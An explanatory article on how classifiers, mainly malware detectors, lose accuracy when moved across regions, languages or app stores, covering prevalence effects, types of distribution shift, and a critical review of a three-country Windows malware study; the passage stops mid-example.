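# Classifiers trained in one region or language and used in others

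## How a change of region or language changes a classifier's errors

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class. Antivirus software uses one to separate malicious files from clean ones, and social networks use them to find hate speech in posts. Chatbot companies place one, called a guard model, between the user and the chatbot to block dangerous requests and replies. These are all safety classifiers, which detect harmful items among mostly harmless ones.

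Developers rarely write a classifier's rules by hand. They collect examples, attach the correct label to each, and fit the classifier to them. The setting the examples come from, such as one company's customers or posts in one language, is called the source, and the setting where the classifier is later used is called the target. Any difference between the statistics of the two is a distribution shift. After a shift, a classifier that performed well on the source can miss more of what it should catch, flag more of what is harmless, or both. Some measures of its performance can also fall sharply while its output for every input stays the same.

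### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A typical classifier gives each input a score, which is higher the more the input resembles the harmful training examples, and flags inputs that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful inputs but also flags more harmless ones. Developers usually choose the threshold using source data, and the classifier then uses the same threshold on target data.

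The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Each rate covers only one class, so neither depends on prevalence, the share of all items that are harmful. Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, does depend on prevalence because flagged items come from both classes. F1, which many papers report, also depends on prevalence because it is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate.

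To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% runs on 100,000 items in three places that differ only in prevalence.

| Prevalence | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 of 50,000 | 500 of 50,000 | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| 10% | 9,500 of 10,000 | 900 of 90,000 | 91.3% | 93.1% |
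| 0.5% | 475 of 500 | 995 of 99,500 | 32.3% | 48.2% |

In the last row two flags out of three fall on something harmless, and the classifier is still the same classifier. With prevalence π, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the formula is

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

and when π is small, the harmless items are so numerous that even 1% of them outweighs nearly everything the classifier rightly caught. This matters for reading published results. An F1 from a balanced test set in one language and an F1 from live traffic in another can differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

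### Covariate, label and concept shift

If x is an input and y is its correct label, then p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y) is the prevalence. The conditional distribution p(x|y) describes what harmful and harmless items each look like, while p(y|x) is the chance that a given input is harmful. Terms for changes in these quantities have been used inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found different names used for the same idea, the same name used for different ideas, and even two definitions of covariate shift within a single paper. Three terms have since become fairly standard.

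Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. The target contains different things, but anything that occurs in both places has the same correct label. Towards Data Science's *Covariate Shift in Malware Classification* gives the example of a fruit classifier whose training data contained a single banana and which then has to classify 10,000 of them. Moving a classifier from a Polish market to a Thai one would cause much the same problem with rambutans, which have the same correct label in both countries but would be rare in the Polish training data.

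Under label shift, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. Tuberculosis looks the same on a chest X-ray in two countries but may be many times as common in one of them. The prevalence table shows a case of pure label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that if p(x|y) is the same in source and target, any fixed classifier has the same detection rate and false positive rate in both. A classifier's output depends on the true label only through the input, so if harmful inputs have the same distribution in both places, the classifier flags the same share of them. Precision still falls where harm is rarer, so a larger share of the flags that reviewers check are false. The best threshold also changes, because a borderline score is weaker evidence of harm where harm is rare.

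Under concept shift the same input has a different correct label. The word "gift" on a package is harmless in English and means poison in German. A change of language is not even necessary: *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, uses its map of soft-drink names across the United States as an example. In symbols, p(y|x) changes. (Label shift can change p(y|x) too, which causes some confusion. During an epidemic a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia, as Lipton and colleagues point out, but nobody has redefined pneumonia.)

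Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, had people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label the same 1,580 English posts for hate speech. Each post had five annotators per country, and the majority decided that country's label. All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. One post contained a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Majorities in Australia, Britain and South Africa called it hateful, but majorities in Singapore and the United States did not. Singapore and South Africa disagreed most, on 26% of the posts, so a classifier that reproduced the South African labels perfectly would be wrong on about a quarter of the posts by Singapore's labels.

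Some of that is surely ordinary disagreement, which any ten people would show. To check, Lee and colleagues drew random groups of five from the annotations on each post, regardless of country, and repeated this 100,000 times. Real pairs of countries agreed less than the random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. The platforms may account for part of this gap, because Lee and colleagues recruited Americans, Singaporeans and everyone else through three different crowdwork platforms. But the platforms seem unlikely to explain all of it, because the South African and British annotators came from the same platform as the Australians, and country pairs with a greater cultural distance tended to agree less.

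### Mixtures

A classifier is rarely equally good at detecting every kind of harmful thing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an antivirus model catches 99% of ransomware (which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) and 60% of banking trojans (which steal credentials for online banking). In the source, 90% of the malware is ransomware and 10% is banking trojans, so the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%. In the target, 40% is ransomware and 60% is banking trojans, so the overall rate is 75.6%. The share of malware that the model misses rises about fivefold, from 4.9% to 24.4%, although its detection rate for each kind is unchanged.

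The proof by Lipton and colleagues does not apply here because it assumes that p(x|y) stays the same. Harmful files as a group look different in the two places, even though their prevalence may be identical and every file keeps its correct label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern separately as sub-population shift, in which the same kinds of file appear in different proportions. It can also count as a covariate shift, which is the more useful description for calculation.

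Actual moves between countries combine several of these changes. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such combinations were rarer than the pure forms and considered them impossible to solve. Their view that combinations are rarer has not held up well. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume that real shifts are combinations and offer a way to split a loss of performance into parts. Their running example is a model that predicts employment from census data, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Part of such a drop comes from familiar but difficult inputs becoming more frequent, part from a changed relation between input and label, and the rest from inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

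The split matters because each problem has a different remedy. Reweighting the old data may fix the first problem, but the second needs new labels or new features, and the third needs new examples of the missing kind. The method requires some labelled data from the target, though less than training a new model would.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition to tabular data, mostly from American states. A change in p(y|x) was the main cause in at least 80% of the 169 source–target pairs with a loss of more than 8 percentage points. A model fitted to taxi trips in New York lost 16.1 points in Bogotá, and the method attributed the whole loss to a change in p(y|x).

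Liu and colleagues suspect that missing information causes much of the change in p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input. An example from Towards Data Science shows how this can happen. Suppose part of a printed digit is covered so that a 3 and an 8 look alike. Guessing "3" is right 90% of the time in a collection where 90% of the covered digits are 3s, but only 10% of the time in a collection where 10% are. If the full digits were visible, the only difference between the collections would be how often each digit appears, which is a covariate shift. Because part of each digit is hidden, p(y|x) changes as well.

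In what looks like a real example from the census data, a model trained in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 fell from 81.7% accuracy to 71.4% in Puerto Rico. When Liu and colleagues added a column on how well each person speaks English, the fall shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They present this as an illustration, not a rigorous analysis, but it suggests that an apparent difference in concept between regions is sometimes due to a missing column. They also guess that missing information is less of a problem for text and images, since the words or pixels usually contain most of what decides the label. That guess looks optimistic for hate speech, given the five-country labels.

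### Reweighting, and inputs that the source never held

If the shift really is a covariate shift, source data can reveal the error in the target. Let e(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong on input x. It is the same in both places, because the classifier gives the same output and the correct label has the same probabilities. Then, summing over all inputs,

target error = Σ p_target(x) e(x) = Σ p_source(x) × [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] × e(x)

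The right-hand side is an average over source data in which each example has the weight p_target(x)/p_source(x), so inputs that are more common in the target than in the source count for more. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) credits the idea to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, who proposed it in 2000. Developers can use these weights in both training and testing.

The malware example shows it working. Among 1,000 malicious files from the source there are 900 pieces of ransomware, of which the model misses 9, and 100 banking trojans, of which it misses 40. Ransomware gets the weight 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and trojans get 0.6/0.1 = 6. The weighted count of misses is 9 × 0.44 + 40 × 6 = 244 out of 1,000, which is the 24.4% from before, and nobody had to label a file in the target. (Somebody did have to know the target's proportions, and to trust that its trojans resemble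 the source's.)

Suppose the source sample had held one banking trojan instead of 100. Its weight would be 600, and the estimate would be near 0% or near 60%, depending on whether the model caught that file. Statisticians know this weakness well; *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that weighting degrades when the ratio is unbounded or varies a lot.

If the source contains no trojans, the ratio used to weight them has a zero denominator. The sum over source data omits them, so no choice of weights can account for them. Suppose the target's malware is 40% ransomware, 30% banking trojans and 30% a third family absent from the source. With miss rates of 1% and 40%, the first two contribute 0.4 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.4 percentage points to the overall miss rate. The third contributes between 0 and 30 points, so the overall miss rate is between 12.4% and 42.4%,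 and source data cannot narrow that range.

Chen and Xia (2026) make the same point more abstractly in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Where the source has no inputs, its p(y|x) is arbitrary because any value fits the source distribution equally well, so data cannot show whether the concept shifted there. To get around this, they pair each target input with nearby source inputs and compare their labels. This gives an upper bound on the target error, provided the classifier's output does not change too abruptly between neighbours.

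For raw text, a change of language is an extreme case of missing overlap, because a collection of English posts contains no Thai sentences. Multilingual language models help somewhat by converting sentences into lists of numbers in which a Thai sentence can be close to its English translation. Chen and Xia's theory also covers such representations. But a representation can lose the information that decides the label, such as how strong an insult is locally, which causes the same problem as the covered digits.

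### Shortcut features and the random held-out split

A classifier uses whatever separates the classes in its training data, including shortcut features, which predict the label only because of how the data happened to be gathered. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. One network recognised cows well on grass but poorly elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token that appears on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at that hospital.

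Malware classifiers can have a similar problem. Analysts tend to collect recent malicious files and clean files of all ages, so the date stamp in a file's header predicts its label. According to Towards Data Science, a model that relies on the date stamp will do badly on any computer that has just installed a software update. The app store an Android program came from can also predict its label.

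A classifier can easily learn a misleading shortcut when its harmful and clean training examples come from different regions. For example, if a company gets its malware samples from Polish banks and its clean files from an American software archive, the classifier can learn to treat Polish text in a file as a sign of malware. When the company sells the product in Poland, the product will then flag ordinary Polish software.

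The usual test may not reveal any of this. Developers set aside a random part of their data before training and count the errors on that part afterwards. This is a good way to detect a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but the random split also gives the held-out part the same distribution as the rest. If half of the collected items are harmful, about half of the test items are too, however common harmful items are where the classifier will be used. The test items also have about the same proportions of ransomware and trojans as the training items, and the same annotators decide the correct answers for both. Any kind of input missing from the whole collection is also missing from the test.

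A classifier can rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label only in data like its training data, and still do well on held-out data with the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on held-out images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes changed corners, and more training images with the original arrangement would not have helped.

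A benchmark can greatly overestimate a classifier's accuracy even when the region stays the same. Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* that classifiers with over 94% accuracy on a standard benchmark lost up to 45% on unseen variants of known malware families.

Held-out accuracy in one region can be a poor guide to which model will be most accurate in another. Liu and colleagues tested 22 algorithms in 200 configurations each. When they constructed a covariate shift from mostly younger to mostly older Californians, source accuracy accounted for 84% of the variation in target accuracy. Between California and Puerto Rico, where most of the loss in accuracy came from a change in p(y|x), it accounted for 19%.

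## Windows malware detectors trained in the United States, Brazil and Japan

Botacin and Gomes (2024), in *Cross-Regional Malware Detection via Model Distilling and Federated Learning*, trained separate detectors on Windows malware from the United States, Brazil and Japan, then ran each detector on malware from the other two countries. All three detectors reached 99% accuracy on malware from their own country. None reached it on malware from the other countries, and the Brazilian detector missed more than half of the foreign malware.

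### The files and the detectors

An antivirus company gave Botacin and Gomes 10,000 malicious files from each country, with no duplicates. It had collected them from infected computers during 2017. The files were programs (EXE files) and libraries (DLL files, which hold code that other programs call). Only the Brazilian collection also had CPL files, the small programs behind the items in the Windows Control Panel.

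The kinds of malware differed too. Password stealers and downloaders, which fetch more malware from the internet, made up 53% of the Brazilian collection, while 40% of the American and Japanese files were ransomware. Botacin and Gomes also ran every file in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does.

| Behaviour in the sandbox | United States | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
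| Network traffic | 53% | 96% | 52% |
| Creates files | 64% | 24% | 70% |
| Modifies files | 63% | 16% | 46% |
| Deletes files | 34% | 12% | 34% |

Ransomware has to go through the victim's files to encrypt them, while a password stealer mostly waits and then sends what it has collected to its operator.

The detectors used static features, which software can read from a file without running it, instead of these recordings. Some came from the file's header, which describes its type and structure, and others from the list of Windows functions that the program calls. The difference in behaviour is still visible in this list, because a program that sends data usually needs network functions. The ten most informative features for the Brazilian files were all network functions, and for the American and Japanese files they were file-system functions.

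Each detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether a file is malicious. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the file's features to reach its verdict. Botacin and Gomes took harmless files from a fresh Windows installation and popular programs from download sites. They kept only files that passed every antivirus engine on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many engines. The training sets had equal numbers of harmless and malicious files. The harmless files were the same for all three countries, so any difference between the detectors comes from the malware.

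Botacin and Gomes then added features, the most informative first, until each detector reached 99% accuracy on files from its own country. The American detector needed 270 features with 2,000 trees and 290 with two trees, and the Brazilian one needed 340. The Japanese one needed about 800 on average and about 1,400 in the worst run. Botacin and Gomes conclude that a single set of features for all countries would be larger than necessary in some and too small in others. With only as many features as the American or Brazilian detector needed, the Japanese detector would have fallen 3 to 4 percentage points short of 99%.

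These counts depend heavily on the accuracy target. To reach 95%, the detectors for the three countries needed 35, 40 and 45 features, which is hardly a difference. The gap opens between 95% and 99%, and in several Japanese runs the accuracy stayed just below 99% while the feature count kept rising. Other algorithms and other ways of ranking the features gave nearly the same counts, so the pattern comes from the files, though probably from a fairly small group of hard-to-classify files in the Japanese collection. The counts are also a poor guide to how well a detector works abroad, since Brazil's count is close to the American one but its detector performed worst in other countries.

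### How Brazilian banking shapes Brazilian malware

An earlier study, *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Botacin, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2020), shows why a country's malware can look so different. It examined 41,084 distinct malicious Windows files from Brazil, gathered between January 2012 and January 2020. Most came from Warsaw, a security plug-in that several large Brazilian banks require customers to install for online banking. The plug-in scans the whole computer and sends any malicious file it finds to a repository that the banks share.

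High inflation pushed Brazil's banks into electronic banking early, and by the 1990s they were as computerised as American banks. According to Botacin (2021), in *Does Your Threat Model Consider Country and Culture?*, criminals were already distributing programs that imitated the banks' own software before banking moved to the web. Customers were used to banking through a desktop program, so another window with the bank's logo did not look strange.

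Several features of the code result from the banks' decisions. Brazilian banks adopted chip-and-PIN cards in 1999, and the malware in the collection was already stealing PINs in 2012, two years before American banks began to issue such cards. Brazilian banking sites also required customers to have Java installed. Botacin and colleagues found a marked increase in malware written in Java from 2016 on, presumably because nearly every victim could run it.

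The lures were also local, with 83% of the file names containing a meaningful Portuguese word and 53% naming a bank or a government institution. Brazilians file their income tax through an internet-connected program, often at the last minute, and one file name translates as "Delayed tax declaration? No Problem!" Once running, the malware often did nothing until the victim opened a bank's website. Some of it then sent the browser to a copy of the site, or passed the traffic through a proxy that the criminals controlled. These methods involve little activity on the victim's files and a lot of network traffic.

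CPL files suited these criminals because Windows runs them on a double-click even though their names do not end in ".exe". Internally they are libraries, and some antivirus products apply different rules to libraries than to programs. Botacin and colleagues saw them in Brazil from 2012, with a peak in 2014, and other researchers reported them in China in 2017. By then Brazilian criminals were already moving to other formats. Conventional Windows programs fell from almost 80% of the collection in 2012 to 50% in 2018 and under 10% in 2019, as scripts and other formats replaced them. A detector that reads only the headers and function lists of Windows programs cannot assess a script, which has neither. The three-country experiment used only conventional program files, so it leaves out a difference between countries that may matter more than any it measured.

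There is also some doubt about what the Brazilian files in that experiment represent. Botacin and Gomes say that the same company collected all three sets in the same year, from the same type of user and with the same technique, which would leave the country as the only difference. However, their description of the Brazilian set closely matches the older collection from bank customers, which covers eight years rather than one. In both, password stealers and downloaders make up 53%, and the share of duplicates is 33%. The older study found network traffic in 96.47% of samples, file creation in 24.64%, file modification in 16.09% and file deletion in 12.09%. The Brazilian figures in the sandbox table are the same numbers, rounded.

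The 10,000 files cannot all be the older collection's files from 2017, because its monthly chart goes no higher than 600 samples, or 7,200 a year. Perhaps Botacin and Gomes only reused the older description. If they also used files from the banks' repository, part of the gap between Brazil and the other countries comes from comparing a bank's plug-in with an ordinary antivirus product. Botacin and colleagues acknowledge that the plug-in's maintainers prioritize financial malware, and ransomware was a marginal part of what it collected. The detectors' failures abroad would still be real, but the change of country would be only part of the reason for them.

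### Results in the other countries

When testing the detectors on data from other countries, Botacin and Gomes varied the number of features up to about 1,450, far more than most of the detectors had needed in their own countries, and compared small forests with large ones. They report the highest or lowest values for some pairs of countries and only an upper limit for others.

| Detector trained in | American malware | Brazilian malware | Japanese malware |
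|---|---|---|---|
| United States | home | 60% at worst, 75% in a later experiment | 95% at best |
| Brazil | below 50% | home | below 50% |
| Japan | at most 90% | at most 90% | home |

The 90% for the Japanese detector is its highest result across American and Brazilian files. It probably achieved this on American files, because in a later experiment it needed extra foreign examples to pass 90% on Brazilian ones.

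Botacin and Gomes call these figures accuracy, but they are almost certainly detection rates on malware alone. The harmless files make it possible to check. At home, accuracy on a balanced set is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless files that the detector passes as clean. If the average is 99%, the detector must pass at least 98% of the harmless files, since the detection rate cannot exceed 100%. Suppose the test abroad had also been half harmless files, of the same kind as before. Even a detector that caught no foreign malware whatever would then have scored

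accuracy = (0% + 98%) / 2 = 49%

A score a little below 50% would mean that the Brazilian detector caught practically nothing, and a score well below that would be impossible. With fewer features, accuracy at home is lower and this minimum drops by a few points. Botacin and Gomes plot the Brazilian detector's results on a scale that starts at 30%. They also describe the tests as runs on the other countries' malware, and in places call the results "detection".

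When a detector is tested on malware alone, it scores below 50% if it misses more than half of the malware, and 0% if it never raises an alarm. Botacin and Gomes take a score below 50% as a sign of "label flipping", meaning that the Brazilian criteria for telling malware from harmless software are totally different from the ones that work elsewhere. That would be a fair reading on a balanced test, where guessing gives 50% and a detector that does much worse must be getting things systematically backwards. On the malware-only Brazilian test, nothing needs to have flipped, and the correct labels certainly have not, because ransomware is malicious in Brazil too.

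A simpler explanation is that the Brazilian detector was trained on too little of the malware that was common elsewhere. About half of the American and Japanese samples produced network traffic and most created files, so a detector trained in either country had many examples of both behaviors. In Brazil, nearly every sample used the network and only a quarter created files, so a detector trained there would have had few examples of malware that mainly attacks files. This would explain why the American detector caught 60% to 75% of Brazilian malware while the Brazilian one caught less than half of American malware. Botacin and Gomes do not put it this way, but they also found that the largest Brazilian forest had only about half as many decision points as the largest American one, which suggests that Brazilian malware was less varied.

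Larger forests caught more foreign malware, although going from two or three trees to 2,000 changed the American detector's results at home by less than one point. With large forests, the American detector's results on Brazilian malware also fluctuated less as features were added. The size of the gain abroad is unclear. In their list of findings, Botacin and Gomes write that larger models raised the American detector's results on foreign malware "from 60% to 95%", but in their results 60% is the worst figure for Brazilian malware and 95% is the best figure for Japanese malware, so the two numbers do not describe an improvement in any one country.

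The experiment did not measure false positives abroad. The harmless files were standard Windows components and popular programs, and nothing in their description suggests that any were chosen for a particular country. An American detector may flag Japanese accounting software or a Brazilian tax program as malware, and these tests would not show it. The Brazilian detector could produce false positives even in Brazil, because it relies on network functions as signs of malware and legitimate Brazilian banking software uses the network heavily. Warsaw, for example, installs a web proxy on the customer's computer, as do some of the password stealers.

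Keeping only files that every VirusTotal engine had cleared makes the task easier still, since it removes harmless programs that look suspicious enough for at least one engine to flag them. An accuracy of 99% on a balanced set can still mean a 1% false positive rate, which is far too high for a computer where nearly every file is clean.

### Brazilian malware abroad

For a long time, American detectors had little need to recognise malware that imitates Brazilian banks. SecurityWeek, reporting on research by the security company Recorded Future (2019), mentions two obstacles to Brazilian criminals working abroad. Brazil's neighbours mostly speak Spanish, and Brazil treats an international payment as a currency exchange, with extra checks against money laundering, which can make it hard to move money stolen in a country such as Chile to Brazil.

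Securelist's *The Tetrade*, a report from the antivirus company Kaspersky, follows four families of Brazilian banking trojans that began to attack customers in other countries. An attempt in 2011 with very basic trojans had little success. The later ones did better, partly because many banks in Brazil also operate elsewhere in Latin America or in Europe, so the criminals already knew some of their targets. The criminals also recruited local partners to translate and handle the stolen money.

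Guildma, one of the four, attacked only Brazilian bank customers in 2015. A later version contained code for stealing from customers in Chile, Uruguay, Peru, Ecuador, Colombia, China and Europe, but newer versions lack it. Javali, first seen in 2017, had confirmed victims in Brazil and Mexico. Grandoreiro, which Securelist considers the most widespread of the four, had victims in Brazil, Mexico, Portugal and Spain.

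The Brazilian version of the fourth family, Melcoz, usually came unpacked, while the versions for Chile and Mexico came packed with commercial tools, VMProtect or Themida. Packing wraps a program inside another one, so static features may describe the wrapper and little of the malware. A detector trained on Brazilian samples of Melcoz could therefore miss it in Mexico, even though the trojan does the same thing in both places.

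Botacin and Gomes concede that their files from 2017 no longer represent the threats in the three countries. They claim only to have shown that such differences can occur and can matter, but they expect differences between countries to be permanent because banks, currencies and payment methods will continue to differ. The history of the four trojans supports both points, since malware crosses borders and its developers adapt it when it does. A company cannot tell from any of this how well a detector from one country would do in another today, because the 60% and 95% figures come from the old mix of malware, which has since changed.

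### Adding foreign files

The obvious fix is to train on malware from all three countries. Botacin and Gomes first trained one global detector from scratch, using the same share of each country's files, and tested it on the rest. It caught over 80% of the malware when trained on 30% of the files, over 90% when trained on 50%, and 99% when trained on 80%.

The results do not really support the researchers' conclusion that sharing files matters more than having many of them. A detector trained on 30% of all three collections had 9,000 malicious files, about as many as each national detector. It scored in the eighties, while the national detectors reached 99% on files from their own countries. The comparison is rough because the 99% also counts harmless files, but it suggests that a global detector needs a good number of examples from each country.

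An antivirus company normally has a working detector already, so Botacin and Gomes also tried adding foreign files to an existing detector's training data. When they added a random 5% of the Brazilian and Japanese files (500 from each country) to the American detector's training data, its detection of Brazilian malware rose from 75% to over 95%. With more foreign files, the detector eventually reached 99% on both the Brazilian and Japanese files, while its accuracy on American files fell from 99% to a little over 98%.

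For this experiment Botacin and Gomes do not say whether they removed the added files from the test. If they did not, the detector could have scored points for recognising files it had already seen. At 5% this hardly matters. Even if the detector recognised every added Brazilian file and learned nothing else, its detection rate would only have risen to

5% + 95% × 75% = 76.25%

so nearly all of the improvement must be on files it had not trained on. When 80% or 90% of the foreign files are in the training data, memory could account for most of the score.

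A bigger caveat is that many of the files resemble each other. Botacin and Gomes removed exact duplicates, but malware developers release one variant after another. In a later part of the experiment, the most productive detection rule matched between 2,000 and 3,400 files, depending on the number of features. Botacin and colleagues describe one Brazilian family, Cleosvaldo, with 129 different files over about seven years. Its developers repeatedly changed the file format and the packing, but all the variants shared some features. A random 5% of a collection will contain a few members of every large family, which gives the detector a good chance of catching the rest, but it will contain none of a family that first appears after training. So the jump from 75% to over 95% shows how fast a detector can catch up once analysts have collected and labelled a fair sample of the local malware, but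 not how well it would do on its first day in a new country.

The other two detectors caught up more slowly. The Brazilian one needed 35% of the foreign files to reach 95% detection. The Japanese one needed half of them, though it made most of its progress with the first 5%. A company that started in Brazil would thus have had to collect many more foreign files than one that started in the United States.

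Botacin and Gomes also tried selecting the foreign files about which the existing detector was least confident, instead of drawing them at random. With 10% of the foreign files, the American detector came close to 99%. The Brazilian detector needed 10% of the files to reach 90%, compared with 25% under random selection, and it still needed many more to reach 99%. The Japanese detector reached 99% on American malware with 10% of the files, but it needed about 15% to pass 90% on Brazilian malware, and its results fluctuated a lot before then.

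Selecting the files the detector is unsure about does not always work better than selecting at random. With 5% of the files selected this way, the American detector passed 90%, no improvement on the more than 95% it had reached on Brazilian malware with a random 5%. One likely reason is that if the detector classifies an unfamiliar trojan as harmless with high confidence, the trojan would be left out of a search for doubtful files, while a random draw might include it. Every file in this experiment was also already known to be malicious. In a real stream of files, many of the doubtful ones would be harmless, and an analyst would have to examine them to find out.

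All these fixes add foreign malware but no foreign harmless software, which may cause a detector to flag ordinary Brazilian programs, much like the detector trained on Polish malware and American clean files. A company repeating the experiment for a new market should collect both malware and harmless programs from that market and report the error rate for each.

### Federated learning and distillation

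Botacin and Gomes present the global detector as a case of federated learning. In federated learning, each participant trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a central server, which merges them. The participants are usually users' devices, and an attacker who controls enough devices can corrupt the merged model. Botacin and Gomes propose using an antivirus company's national subsidiaries instead, since the company trusts them and their analysts check the files first.

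In Botacin and Gomes's experiments with pooled files, the countries send malware samples to the server, which trains on them. Botacin and Gomes also describe a way of training trees separately and merging them into one forest, but they do not compare such a forest with one trained on pooled files. They tried a published federated method too, but cut it down to one participant and one round. By their own account, that left only a version of the distillation method they were already using.

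For a single company this may not matter, since it can send malware from São Paulo to its headquarters without much trouble. It matters to separate companies that want to help each other without handing over files. They would need to know how much detection is lost when only parameters travel, and the three-country experiment gives no answer. (Work on federated malware detection continues, often with other questions in view. Augello, De Paola and Lo Re (2025), in *M2FD*, apply it to mobile malware that changes over time.)

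The company then has to deliver the global detector to its customers. Antivirus companies usually run a large model on their own servers and a smaller, faster one on each customer's computer. Botacin and Gomes make the small model by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the verdicts of a large "teacher". The student needs files to learn from, but it uses the teacher's verdicts in place of the correct labels, so a company can do this even if it has lost the original training data. To make a random forest easier to shrink, Botacin and Gomes also changed it so that its trees use different numbers of features. The company can then add trees to the small model, starting with the simplest, until it is accurate enough.

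All the students reached 99% in their own countries, but they needed more features than before. With the country's own detector as teacher, the number rose from 290 to 300 for the American student, from 340 to 400 for the Brazilian one and from 800 to 900 for the Japanese one. With the global detector as teacher, they needed 1,000, 1,500 and 1,200 respectively. The teacher's mistakes pass to the student, which according to Botacin and Gomes needs extra features to make up for them.

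Extra features slow down scans on the customer's computer. Antivirus products often run a set of rules derived from the model instead of the model itself. Each rule lists the properties that a malicious file must have. Botacin and Gomes turned their detectors into such rules and used them to scan a Windows system with 127 gigabytes of data. The scan took 13 minutes and 57 seconds with rules from a detector with 1,100 features, and 19 minutes and 33 seconds, or 40% longer, with rules from one with 1,700 features. So a company that wants to provide worldwide coverage in every country has to accept slower scans, even in countries where most of the foreign malware may never appear.

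### Six months of new malware

The experiments so far mix files from the whole year, so a detector can be trained on a file from December and tested on one from March. In practice, a company can train a detector only on past files. Botacin and Gomes therefore ordered the files by the date VirusTotal first recorded them, trained on the first half of 2017 and tested on the second half, with 980 malicious files per country each month.

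They compared three ways of running the detectors. In the simplest, each country's detector was left unchanged for six months. The Brazilian detector did worst and got worse over time, which agrees with earlier reports that Brazilian malware changes quickly. In the second, a drift detector monitored the errors and triggered retraining when they became more frequent. This stopped the Brazilian detector's decline. The American detector was also retrained, in the fourth month, but the Japanese one never was. No country's detection rate rose above its original level.

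In the last arrangement, Botacin and Gomes trained a global detector on the first half-year's files from all three countries. Each month they updated it with the previous months' files and distilled a new detector for each country. Detection rose in all three. Brazilian malware was still the hardest to catch, but by a much smaller margin. They conclude that retraining keeps a detector from getting worse but only federated learning improves it.

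The last arrangement differed from the one before it in several ways. Its detectors learned from all three countries' files, were updated every month whether or not drift had occurred, and used between 1,100 and 1,500 features, while the locally retrained detectors never used more than 800. Any of these differences could have raised the detection rate. Isolating the effect of the foreign files would require a fourth arrangement, in which each country's detector gets monthly updates and just as many features but only local files. Botacin and Gomes did not test this, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the other countries' malware.

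## Malware detectors moved to another app store, dataset or computer

A detector may do worse on files from another country because of the country itself or because of how the files were collected. In the three-country experiment, a single company supplied all the malware, yet there was still some doubt about the Brazilian part. Most collections combine malware from far more sources.

### How a detector learns to recognise the app store

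Researchers who need Android apps often take them from AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources, including Google Play and several Chinese app stores. AndroZoo also records how many antivirus engines flag each app. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) calculated where apps drawn at random from AndroZoo come from. About 80% of all apps come from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least 10 engines come from Chinese stores. A researcher who uses clean apps as the harmless class and heavily flagged ones as malware is therefore largely comparing apps from Google Play with apps from Chinese stores.

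To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets, each combining the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play with a different set of 1,000 malicious apps. The malicious apps came from the Chinese stores Anzhi and AppChina in the first dataset and from Google Play in the second. At least 10 antivirus engines had flagged each malicious app. They trained and tested a linear classifier on each dataset, using the features of two published detectors. DREBIN uses an app's permissions, function calls and web addresses, while OPSEQS uses short sequences of program instructions.

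| | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, detection rate | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| DREBIN, precision | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| DREBIN, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| OPSEQS, detection rate | 88.3% | 73.4% |
| OPSEQS, precision | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |

Accuracy hardly changes because ten in eleven apps are harmless, so a detector that labelled every app harmless would score 90.9%. False positives also rise. Scaled to the full 10,000 harmless apps, the precision figures imply about 32 false positives for DREBIN in the first dataset and 64 in the second, although both contain the same harmless apps.

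The web address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. A linear classifier gives every feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features an app has. To see how the address could get such a weight, suppose (the numbers are invented) that 60% of Google Play apps contain it, perhaps because they ask users for a rating there, and 5% of apps in Chinese stores do, and that malicious and harmless apps in the same store contain it equally often.

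1. In the dataset with Chinese malware, the address then occurs in 60% of harmless apps and 5% of malicious ones. Finding it multiplies the odds that the app is harmless by 60/5 = 12.
2. The address is missing from 40% of harmless apps and 95% of malicious ones, so its absence multiplies the odds of malware by 95/40, or about 2.4.
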